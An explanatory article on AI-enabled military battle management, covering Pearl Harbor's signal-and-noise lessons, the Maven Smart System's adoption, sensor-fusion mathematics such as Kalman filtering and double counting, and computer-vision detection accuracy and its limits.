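# AI in Military Battle Management and Command and Control: Separating Signal from Noise in Operations

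## What is a battle management system, and why must it separate signal from noise?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. A battle management system is software that gathers information about a fight, shows it to commanders and transmits their orders. Armed forces have used such software for decades, mostly as a digital map with a message service attached. Since about 2017, it has also included AI models that go through video, images and text that no staff has time to look at, mark what seems important and sometimes propose what to do about it. Software that informs or advises while a person keeps the formal decision is called a decision-support system. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform, which the data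 company Palantir builds.

In a hypothetical case, a brigade holds the south bank of a river with two bridges, and its commander has one reserve battalion, enough to defend only one of them. Over one evening, the headquarters receives drone video, radar plots, intercepted radio messages, patrol reports and telephone calls from villagers. The staff adds this information to a common operating picture, a map of friendly, enemy and civilian positions that several headquarters share. When several reports seem to concern the same vehicle, the system combines them into a track, a running record of one object's identity, position and movement.

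The fact the commander needs from that traffic is that a column of trucks is carrying pontoon sections towards a quiet bend between the bridges, which means the enemy intends to cross where nobody is waiting. Most of the other reports are also about trucks, including some owned by farmers and others taking civilians away from the front.

If the commander decides to attack the column, the staff works through a kill chain, a sequence that US doctrine divides into six steps: find the object, fix its position, track it, match it to a weapon and obtain approval, engage it, and assess the damage. Each step depends on the one before, so if somebody mistakes a bus for a pontoon truck at the start, the error carries into the later steps until somebody else catches it.

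The column is a dynamic target because the brigade found it during operations and it is moving. A fuel depot thirty kilometres to the north is a deliberate target, a fixed site that planners chose and studied in advance. The staff is prone to different mistakes with each. Its information about the column is fresh, but it has perhaps twenty minutes to judge it. The staff had weeks to study the depot, but the file describes the site as it was when last observed.

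### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

The terms signal and noise come from radio engineering. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter applied them to intelligence in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which asked how the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 could surprise a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. She concluded, in a passage that appears in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), that the government had the relevant materials but failed to anticipate the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". The signals included decoded cables and ship movements. The noise was a blizzard of conflicting or erroneous information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Intelligence professionals still call this difficulty "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem".

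Much of what she called noise consisted of sensible reports that pointed somewhere else. There was, she wrote, "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations", and those interpretations looked wrong only after the event. This makes filters hard to build, because somebody has to write or train the rule for what counts as relevant before anyone knows which reports will turn out to matter. In the river case, a model trained to find tanks would miss the pontoon trucks even if it found every tank.

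The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* puts more emphasis than Wohlstetter does on information the Americans never had. They could read Japan's diplomatic code, but the Japanese army and navy used different ones, and the navy changed its codes several times in the months before the attack. The disagreement matters in practice because better filtering helps only if the signal is in the data collected. Pearl Harbor provides examples of three kinds of failure that are worth distinguishing.

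*The signal was never collected.* The Japanese task force that attacked Pearl Harbor kept strict radio silence on its way there. Days before the attack, navy analysts in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that they did not know exactly where four Japanese aircraft carriers were.

A warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Washington more than ten months early, but nobody recognised it as one. In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a report from the Peruvian minister there that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor in the event of trouble with the United States. The National WWII Museum explains that the United States had too few sources in Japan to check the report and no independent agency to compare it with other civilian and military reports.

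*Somebody noticed the signal, but it did not reach the person deciding.* On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two army privates at a radar station on Oahu saw a large formation approaching and telephoned a warning. The lieutenant who took the call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from the mainland, so he told the privates not to worry and did not pass the report on. Many of the 22 conclusions and recommendations in Congress's 1946 inquiry report concerned the coordination of intelligence and the sharing of information.

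The lieutenant had some reason for his assumption, since American bombers really were on their way. If analysts passed every doubtful report upwards, the commander would have to sort through them instead. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its case, treats the choice of when to warn as a formal decision problem. An analyst sees some signals in a fast-changing situation and revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios. The analyst must then either alert the decision maker now, which risks a false alarm, or wait until more is known, when the alert may come too late to be useful.

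AI filtering mainly helps a force find signals that it has already collected but not recognised. Shared maps and automatic routing help with signals that get held up on their way to a commander. Neither helps much with things no sensor recorded, and a busy, detailed map can make such gaps harder to see. Filtering also creates a new way to miss a signal, because a person may never see a report that the software ranks low.

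### How much there is to read

Commercial satellite imagery gives some idea of the volume. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, a satellite imaging company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The figure appears in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. At that rate, Maxar would need some 31,000 analysts working every day to review all its images. This is an executive's rough estimate, and no military staff would want to inspect every square kilometre of sea and farmland in those images. But the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar's. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody ever watched the footage.

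Besides handling the volume of data, analysts had to gather it from separate systems, which left less time for analysis. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the founding director of Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven Smart System. He said in a March 2026 interview that before such tools, his people spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and about 3 percent analysing it, which is roughly twenty minutes of analysis in a twelve-hour shift. These figures are his recollection rather than a measurement, and he has strong reason to make the old way of working look bad, but others describe similar problems. Analysts went from one disconnected system to the next, sometimes carrying printouts between terminals. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that getting from a detection to a strike took eight or nine systems, with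 people moving the information between them by hand.

If Cukor's proportions are even roughly right, they explain why commanders find these platforms attractive even without advanced AI. If software removed just a third of the assembly work, the time left for analysis would grow from 3 percent of the day to about 35 percent, nearly twelve times as much. Commanders would then have to decide whether their staffs use that time to examine each target more closely or to process more targets.

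Collecting data in one place does not show which of it matters. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, told a 2026 conference in Brussels that "we're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom and strategic insight", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

### From SAGE to Maven

The first large computer system for battle management was the US Air Force's Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, which entered service in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to direction centres, where room-sized computers combined them into tracks of aircraft. Operators selected a track on a screen with a light gun, and the computer calculated a course for an interceptor. SAGE's filtering problem was narrow because everything it followed was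 in the sky, nearly all of its data came from radar, and operators could explain most tracks by checking them against flight plans.

The digital map systems of the 1990s covered far more of the battlefield but did far less sorting. In 1996 the Pentagon introduced the Global Command and Control System, which gave distant headquarters a common operating picture. The US Army also began putting digital maps into its vehicles, which reported their own positions automatically using satellite navigation. This gave commanders a good picture of their own side. Most enemy symbols, however, appeared only after a person had seen something, judged it worth reporting and typed it in, so people were still separating the signal from the noise.

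The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to that sorting work, especially to drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir joined soon afterwards. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows detections from AI models and many other feeds on one map, and lets users plan and order a strike from the same screen.

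Since 2019 the Pentagon has also been working to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies, a broader effort it now calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. CJADC2 is a goal that many systems are supposed to serve, which makes progress hard to judge. Maven has become the closest thing it has to a common front end. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the effort and had yet to specify concrete goals and track progress towards them. More than a year later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that people familiar with the work complained that the department had disclosed very little about moving beyond fragmented deployments.

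### How widely forces use these systems

Maven has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at over 100,000 on 22 September, the latest count the Pentagon has made public (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the increase to the war with Iran. All the combatant commands now use the platform, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes work to extend it to supply chains, force readiness and budgets.

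The number of users is a poor measure of how heavily a force relies on a system, because a headquarters can come to depend on it for routine work well before most of its people have logged in. In August 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* announced a licence that would give "all Marines" access to Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the licence in practice covered only specified commands, and only on the military's secret-level network. About 5,500 Marines, or some 3 percent of the active force, used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit. A new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and opens the platform to every command, including the reserves. It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret versions, according to an unnamed source cited in *Marine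 Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). By the time the agreement took effect, the Corps had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

The Pentagon has also moved to make Maven permanent. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this status would provide the "stable funding and resourcing necessary" for development and integration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In August a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options", and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met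 the deadline. But its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the platform. In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard also wants it.

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The system had met the requirements of NATO's operational command, and a separate security board had cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network for exercises and real missions, but the rollout across subordinate headquarters was still to come. NATO keeps the data on its own servers, and its staff built and deployed more than 50 applications on the platform during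 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

Maven is one of several such systems. NATO's land forces are adopting Systematic's SitaWare Headquarters under a separate project that reached initial capability in June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability*. France has its own battle management software, and so does Ukraine, which has used its Delta system through years of full-scale war. But individual allies have begun to buy Maven, an American platform, for themselves. Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). The deal runs for five years and costs $300 million, according to the Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*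 (2026).

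## How do separate data feeds become one picture of the battlefield?

Software produces each symbol on a common operating picture by working out which readings from several sensors concern the same object, then combining them into one estimate of what the object is and where it is. Engineers call this data fusion. Following one of the pontoon trucks from the river example shows how fusion works and how the resulting map can look more certain than the sensor data justify.

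Engineers usually divide the work according to the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence body whose data fusion group devised it in the late 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard. The model sorts fusion problems into numbered levels, from raw signals at Level 0 to the system's own performance at Level 4. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evolution of the JDL Model* that data may pass between the levels in any order. Some of them helped to write the original model, and they are relaxed about revising it.

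### From sensor reading to symbol

At Level 0, software cleans up the raw signals. A radar on the south bank picks up an echo from across the river, and a drone's camera records a patch of pixels that differs from the road around it. Filters remove echoes from trees and buildings. A computer-vision model trained on labelled images marks the patch as a truck, though such models' error rates depend heavily on conditions.

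The two sensors describe the truck differently. The radar gives a distance and bearing from its own mast, the drone gives a spot in a video frame, and each has its own clock. Software has to convert both readings to the same map coordinates and the same time before it can compare them. A truck travelling at 30 km/h covers more than 80 metres in ten seconds, so a clock that is ten seconds out misplaces the truck by about as much as a mediocre sensor would.

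Level 1 deals with individual objects. The system already has a track for this truck because a patrol reported it minutes ago. The software uses that track to predict where the truck should be now, then checks whether the new reading is close enough to be the same vehicle. If it is, the software updates the track's position and speed; otherwise, it starts a new track.

At Level 2, the system looks for relationships. Eleven more trucks are on the same road at the same speed, and an engineer unit has just sent a radio message from the same area. Once the software links these records, the truck looks like part of a bridging column, which its own track would not have shown. Level 3 predicts what may happen next, such as the column reaching the quiet bend in forty minutes. Some systems also recommend a response, increasingly with the help of language models.

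Level 4 covers the condition of the system itself, including whether its sensors are aligned. If the drone's camera points one degree off the direction the software assumes, an object five kilometres away will appear almost 90 metres from its true position. Every reading from that camera will be wrong in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not help. Somebody has to check the camera's readings against a landmark whose position is known.

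The end product is a symbol on a map. Steinberg and colleagues note that software engineers distinguish an entity, which is a thing in the world, from an object, which is the machine's representation of it. Commanders see only these objects. If a truck pulls into a barn, its symbol may keep moving down the road on the map.

### How two positions become one

Suppose the radar puts the truck 3,000 metres along the road from the western bridge, with an error of 100 metres. The drone puts it at 3,150 metres, with an error of 50 metres. "Error" here means the standard deviation. If a sensor's readings follow a bell curve around the true position, about two thirds of them fall within that distance of it.

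A simple average would give 3,075 metres, but it would treat the two sensors as equally good. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its error:

- Radar: 1 ÷ 100² = 0.0001
- Drone: 1 ÷ 50² = 0.0004

The two add up to 0.0005, so the radar gets a weight of 0.2 and the drone 0.8. The merged position is 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 3,150 = 3,120 metres. The merged variance is 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000, and its square root gives an error of about 45 metres.

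The drone's error is half the radar's, so the drone counts for four times as much because the method squares the errors. Including the radar reduces the error from the drone's 50 metres to 45. Li (2026) proves in *State Estimation* that no other weighted average does better, as long as the two errors are independent.

The formula that gives the 45-metre error does not use the distance between the two readings. If the drone had placed the truck at 5,000 metres, the formula would still have given an error of 45 metres, for a point on the road where neither sensor had detected anything. The software therefore has to check that the readings match before it merges them. With these two sensors, the typical gap between readings of the same truck is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres, so a gap of 150 metres is unremarkable, but one of 2,000 metres almost certainly means there are two vehicles.

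Since the truck is moving, the system has to keep repeating the calculation. The best-known method for this is the Kalman filter, which *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) describes as "a no-data prediction step followed by a data-driven correction step". Suppose the track gives the truck's speed as 30 km/h, with an error of 5 km/h. After one minute without new data, the filter moves the truck's estimated position 500 metres along the road and widens the position error from 45 to about 95 metres, because the speed may be wrong. When another drone reading arrives, with an error of 50 metres, the filter merges it with the prediction in the same way the system merged the radar and drone readings. The new reading gets a weight of 0.78, and the error falls back to about 44 metres.

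The accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumptions about what the object is and how it moves. Li gives the example of something that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If it is an aeroplane that has been heading west, it is probably near Wuhan, but if it is a hypersonic missile, it could be almost anywhere on Earth. If the vision model mislabels an object, its track can therefore have the wrong position as well as the wrong identity.

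A Kalman filter stores only the latest estimate and its error, without the readings behind them. That makes it fast enough to follow thousands of objects, but it also means that the track alone doesn't show which sensors contributed to it.

### How fusion creates false confidence

The merging formula assumes that reports are independent, but military networks often deliver the same report by several routes. Suppose the drone has left and the brigade has only the radar's report, with its error of 100 metres. The radar sends this report both directly to the brigade and to the division, which assigns the truck a new track number and forwards the track to the brigade. The brigade's software treats the two copies as independent reports, merges them and shows an error of about 71 metres, although the actual error is still 100 metres.

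Nobody has looked at the truck a second time, so the real error is still 100 metres. If the staff sent a drone to search a circle with the displayed error as its radius, it would cover half the area it should.

Engineers call this double counting or rumour propagation. It gets worse when headquarters exchange tracks continuously, because data can return to its sender and look like confirmation. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a key challenge in fusion across networks. Li gives an example in which two participants start with the same single estimate and take turns sending each other their latest version. The variance shrinks to a half, a third, a fifth, an eighth and a thirteenth of its original value, and continues towards zero. For the radar report, the displayed error would be 71 metres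 after one exchange and 28 metres after five.

After the third exchange, the display would show an error of 45 metres, the same figure the radar and the drone achieved together. A commander could not tell from the error figures that one track rests on two sensors and the other on a single radar reading that has been round the network three times.

The same thing happens with judgements about what an object is. Suppose it seems equally likely that the truck is or is not carrying pontoons, and then an observer who is right 65 percent of the time reports that it is. The probability that it is carrying pontoons is now 65 percent. Matching reports from two more independent, equally reliable observers would raise that to about 86 percent, but two copies of the first report would leave it at 65 percent.

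Many reports are only partly independent. Two drones may carry different cameras but rely on the same faulty map. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases: when reports have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, *k* of them are equivalent to *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above two. A long list of sources beside a track may therefore add much less information than it appears to. Shao and colleagues also tested language models that combine reports, and found that telling the models to count each source only once improved the answers in some cases and made them worse in others.

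When engineers can't tell how far two reports overlap, they can use a more cautious method called covariance intersection. Its error figure won't be too small, whatever the overlap, provided the original error figures were sound. If it is given the radar report twice, it correctly returns an error of 100 metres. But it can waste good evidence. When it combines the radar and drone reports on a single road, it does no better than the drone's own 50 metres, even though the two sensors were independent. Gustafsson and Hendeby teach in their course on sensor fusion that a conservative error figure is better than one that is too small. That seems right for a staff deciding whether to fire near a village, but an air-defence crew with seconds to act may have more reason to worry about the lost precision.

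Engineers can also check whether the displayed errors are believable. If a track's displayed error is 28 metres but accurate new readings keep landing 100 metres from the prediction, something is wrong. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends treating such persistent deviations as a sign that the designers have overlooked a correlation, a timing error or a noise problem. The check needs fresh readings from outside the loop, so it cannot work when headquarters only pass an old track back and forth.

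### Wrong matches

Matching is easy when one truck is alone on a road, but harder in traffic. On the north bank, the pontoon column passes through a village as several farmers are driving home. At a junction, a pontoon truck and a farm truck are 60 metres apart. The pontoon truck's predicted position has an error of 95 metres and the next drone reading has an error of 50 metres, so either vehicle would count as a match.

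If the software picks the wrong one, the tracks can swap. The record labelled "pontoon truck" then follows the farmer's vehicle, while the real pontoon truck is tracked as "civilian". Later readings may still fit both tracks, since each is following a real vehicle, so the consistency check that exposes a wrong error figure would not detect the swap. Some trackers reduce this risk by keeping several possible matches open until later readings make one more likely, but this takes more computing power and gives the user a less definite picture.

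Other matching errors change how many trucks the commander sees. If the software fails to match radar and drone detections of the same truck, a column of twelve can appear as twenty. If it merges two trucks travelling close together, the column looks smaller than it is. Matching is harder when headquarters exchange finished tracks over slow links. *Track-To-Track Association for Fusion of Dimension-Reduced Estimates* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that save bandwidth by sending a reduced version of each track, which leaves the receiver with less information for deciding whether two tracks belong to the same vehicle.

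### Lost sources and old records

To correct exactly for double counting, a system needs to know the provenance of each track (where its information came from and by what route). *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that this requires tracking the provenance of every new piece of information through all earlier exchanges. In a network of identical sensors, that is mainly a bookkeeping problem. It is much harder in a brigade headquarters, where a villager's telephone call may become a line in a patrol report, then a sentence in an intelligence summary, and finally a symbol that an officer places on the map by hand. Intelligence services also often conceal the source of a report to protect it. An officer who receives two such reports may have no way to find out that both came from the same villager.

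Position estimates also become less accurate as they age. Suppose the drone leaves just after helping to fix the truck's position to within 45 metres. If the truck's speed is uncertain by 5 km/h, the error grows to more than 800 metres after ten minutes and about five kilometres after an hour, even if the driver never turns off the road. A good tracker calculates this growth, and *Modified Covariance Intersection for Data Fusion in Distributed Non-homogeneous Monitoring Systems Network* (2019) extends the idea to networks by enlarging a station's error for periods when it did not detect the object. But if the map shows the same crisp symbol throughout, the commander has to click on it or remember to ask to find out how large the error has become.

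The calculation does not give the same protection for buildings. The fuel depot north of the river will be in the same place next year, so the error in its position should not grow. But its use can change, and a tracker has no equation for that. If the army moves out and refugees move in, the record can still be accurate to the metre on position but wrong on use, which is its most important field. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary US military assessment of the strike on a school in Minab blamed intelligence maps that did not show the building's conversion to civilian use.

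The useful date in the depot's record is when somebody last checked the fact that makes the building a target. A single "last updated" date would not be enough, because a new satellite photograph may refresh the record today even though nobody has reconsidered the depot's label for ten years.

### How Maven puts the picture together

The Maven Smart System does this at the scale of a theatre of war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Its sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Adding sources reduces gaps in coverage, but it also creates more ways for the same report to arrive twice. Among 179 sources there are nearly 16,000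 pairs, any of which might share an origin.

Many military sensors have their own data formats, so Maven must repeat the conversion described above for each format. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven, Probasco (2024) singles out the ability to add sensors that were not part of the original design. In an October 2021 exercise, other services and commands connected their own software and hardware to the platform. This flexibility makes fusion harder, because a new feed is useful in a weighted average only if somebody knows how large its errors are.

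Palantir's software places the converted data in a shared data model that the company calls an ontology. A vehicle, a unit or a building becomes an object with properties, and links connect it to other objects. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* describes the objects and links as the "nouns" of an organisation and the actions users can take as its "verbs". In the river example, the truck, the engineer unit and the intercepted message would be nouns, and assigning a drone to follow the truck would be a verb. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, a military ontology can connect information on force readiness to the processes behind reconnaissance and target selection.

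This arrangement makes Level 2 work much easier because an analyst who clicks on the truck can follow its links instead of searching another database. But if an analyst links the truck to the wrong unit, the mistake can spread to every application that uses the shared record. However, someone has to correct the record only once, which was hardly possible when the same fact was stored in several disconnected systems.

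Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images and drone video. Friendly forces and places that must not be struck, such as schools and hospitals, appear in blue. Analysts can confirm or reject the models' labels. A school or hospital is outlined in blue only if someone has added it to the list of protected sites, so a building without an outline may be a legitimate target or may be missing from the list.

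Users notice the single map most. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Maven's founders wanted "a kind of Google Earth for war", on which a user could click on a white dot and get its coordinates for a strike. Defense One reported that Stanley's count of the systems it replaced had changed from eight or nine to "six, eight, ten" by September 2026. This suggests that the number varies between headquarters or that nobody has counted carefully.

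Users of the common map do not all see the same information. Maven restricts data and adapts its interface according to a person's role and security clearance, as Probasco describes, and this helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. Without these controls, the United States would probably share far less with its allies. But an allied officer who can see a track but not its sources cannot tell whether it confirms a report from the officer's own country or repeats it.

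Public accounts of Maven do not make clear how much of the fusion the software performs. CSIS writes that the interface "fuses all available sources", which could mean that Maven calculates one merged position for each truck, or that it displays the radar track, the yellow box and the intercept as layers on one map. Probasco deliberately leaves out technical details because the system is in operational use. Stanley, quoted by Klare, calls it "a single visualization tool", which fits the second meaning at least as well as the first. If Maven only displays the layers, the analyst merges them by eye. Three symbols close together look like three confirmations, so the analyst has to check whether they all came from the same radar.

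## How accurately can machines detect what matters?

Before a computer-vision model draws a box around a truck, it scores how closely that patch of the image matches the trucks in its training images, usually from 0 to 1. It draws the box only if the score is above a threshold that someone has set. With a lower threshold, the model finds more real trucks, including some half hidden by trees, but it also mistakes more buses, sheds and shadows for trucks.

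The hit rate is the share of real objects that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of irrelevant objects that it wrongly flags. Engineers plot the two rates against each other at every possible threshold to get a receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that comes from radar. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal line, because it would flag the same share of launchers as of farm trucks. A good detector's curve bends towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve, so a force that wants a better curve needs a better model, sensor or set of training images.

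An analyst deciding how far to trust a box on the screen needs to know the detector's precision, which neither rate measures. Precision is the share of flagged objects that the detector identified correctly.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a satellite survey covers 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The detector has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 90 of the launchers and 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles. Only 90 of the 585 flagged vehicles are launchers, so precision is about 15 percent.

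The table shows what happens when the staff moves the threshold, assuming that the scores of launchers and of other vehicles follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 36 | 50 | 56% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A staff that wants warning of a missile attack may accept the low threshold and the extra checking it requires, but a staff choosing what to bomb in a town should not. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson describes an argument she has heard for tolerating more errors at sea. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, almost everything still there belongs to the enemy, so it matters less whether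 the software can identify each ship. The force would still have to keep its own vessels out of danger.

That argument relies on the base rate, the share of objects that are real targets. If only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same detector's precision would fall below 2 percent. If half were launchers, its precision would be about 95 percent. A developer who tests a model on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles can therefore honestly report 95 percent precision, even though the user will get 15 percent in the survey.

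Accuracy, the figure officials and journalists quote most often, can hide all this. If it means the share of all objects the software classifies correctly, the detector in the example is 95 percent accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers.

### What a second sensor adds

A staff can raise precision by requiring a second sensor to flag the same vehicle. If the second sensor has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 launchers (90 percent of the 90 the first flagged) and about 25 other vehicles (5 percent of the 495 the first flagged). Precision rises from 15 to about 77 percent, but the number of missed launchers rises from 10 to 19.

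The staff could instead accept a flag from either sensor. It would then miss only one launcher but have about 965 false alarms, for a precision of 9 percent. Two sensors together offer better choices than one, but the staff must still choose between more missed launchers and more false alarms.

As with merged positions, the gain shrinks when the sensors share a cause of error. A tanker lorry may have the same long outline as a launcher in both a drone's camera and a satellite's. If half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, 248 of them pass the check instead of 25. With 81 launchers still flagged, precision is about 25 percent. A radar and a camera work better together than two cameras because fewer things cause errors in both, but two models trained on the same badly labelled images can share errors even if their sensors differ.

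### What the published measurements show

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The models identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and their accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes the Bloomberg report.

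Maven's 60 percent appears to be a hit rate, and without a false alarm rate, nobody can work out how many of its detections were wrong. The 84 percent describes one group of analysts, and another group with worse images or less time might have done much worse. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had trouble judging its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

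An earlier figure was higher. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017. The algorithm worked on video from one type of drone in the Middle East. The later figure is probably lower because the tasks were harder and the conditions more varied, not because the software was worse.

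These numbers are all out of date, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2023 and has since changed the models. The agency's recent public statements mostly report speed and volume. Markham (2026), in *National Security Space Programs*, told Congress that the models produce millions of detections and have cut detection time by up to 80 percent "in some cases". Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, expects the agency's data to more than triple by fiscal 2032 and describes computer vision as a way to triage it.

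*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that the agency's then director called telling combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting. He cited an 80 percent improvement in the delay before models produce their results as the best measure of the year's progress. That improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the models make fewer errors.

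The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no scores. The agency also accredits models, and had approved two by May 2025. According to the agency's *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), accreditation assesses how developers built and tested a model. This gives a commander some idea of how careful the developers were, but not of how many targets, such as launchers, the model will miss.

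None of these statements gives a hit rate, false alarm rate or precision. The agency has a reason to keep such figures secret, since an enemy could use them to decide where to hide. But without them, outsiders must rely on old numbers, and Livingstone was still quoting the 2024 figures in March 2026. Her article also includes a more recent estimate from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He told her that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

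### Why results fall in new conditions

A vision model learns whatever separates one label from another in its training images, which can include the background. If nearly every truck in those images stands on pale sand, the model learns to identify trucks partly by their contrast with the sand. It may then miss a truck on a green hillside, where that contrast is absent.

Maven models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the project. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, Manson told The Wire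 China.

The scores recovered after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the contractors retrain the models. But retraining took time, and a force most wants speed in the opening days of a war. It also required images of the enemy's equipment in the current weather, which were available only after the invasion began.

A familiar region does not guarantee good results either. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop in the desert of western Iraq, where weather can quickly change how the terrain looks. Accuracy also depends on the sensor. Radar images look nothing like photographs, so a good score on one does not show how well a system will do on the other. On a drone boat with a single camera, a splash of seawater can interrupt tracking.

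Labelling is a large part of the difficulty, since one algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The Maven team first used volunteers from the armed services, but their work was inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The NGA has since put out a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER that can train a model for a unit's needs in hours or days instead of months. That would help a lot in a case like Ukraine, provided the unit can get the images.

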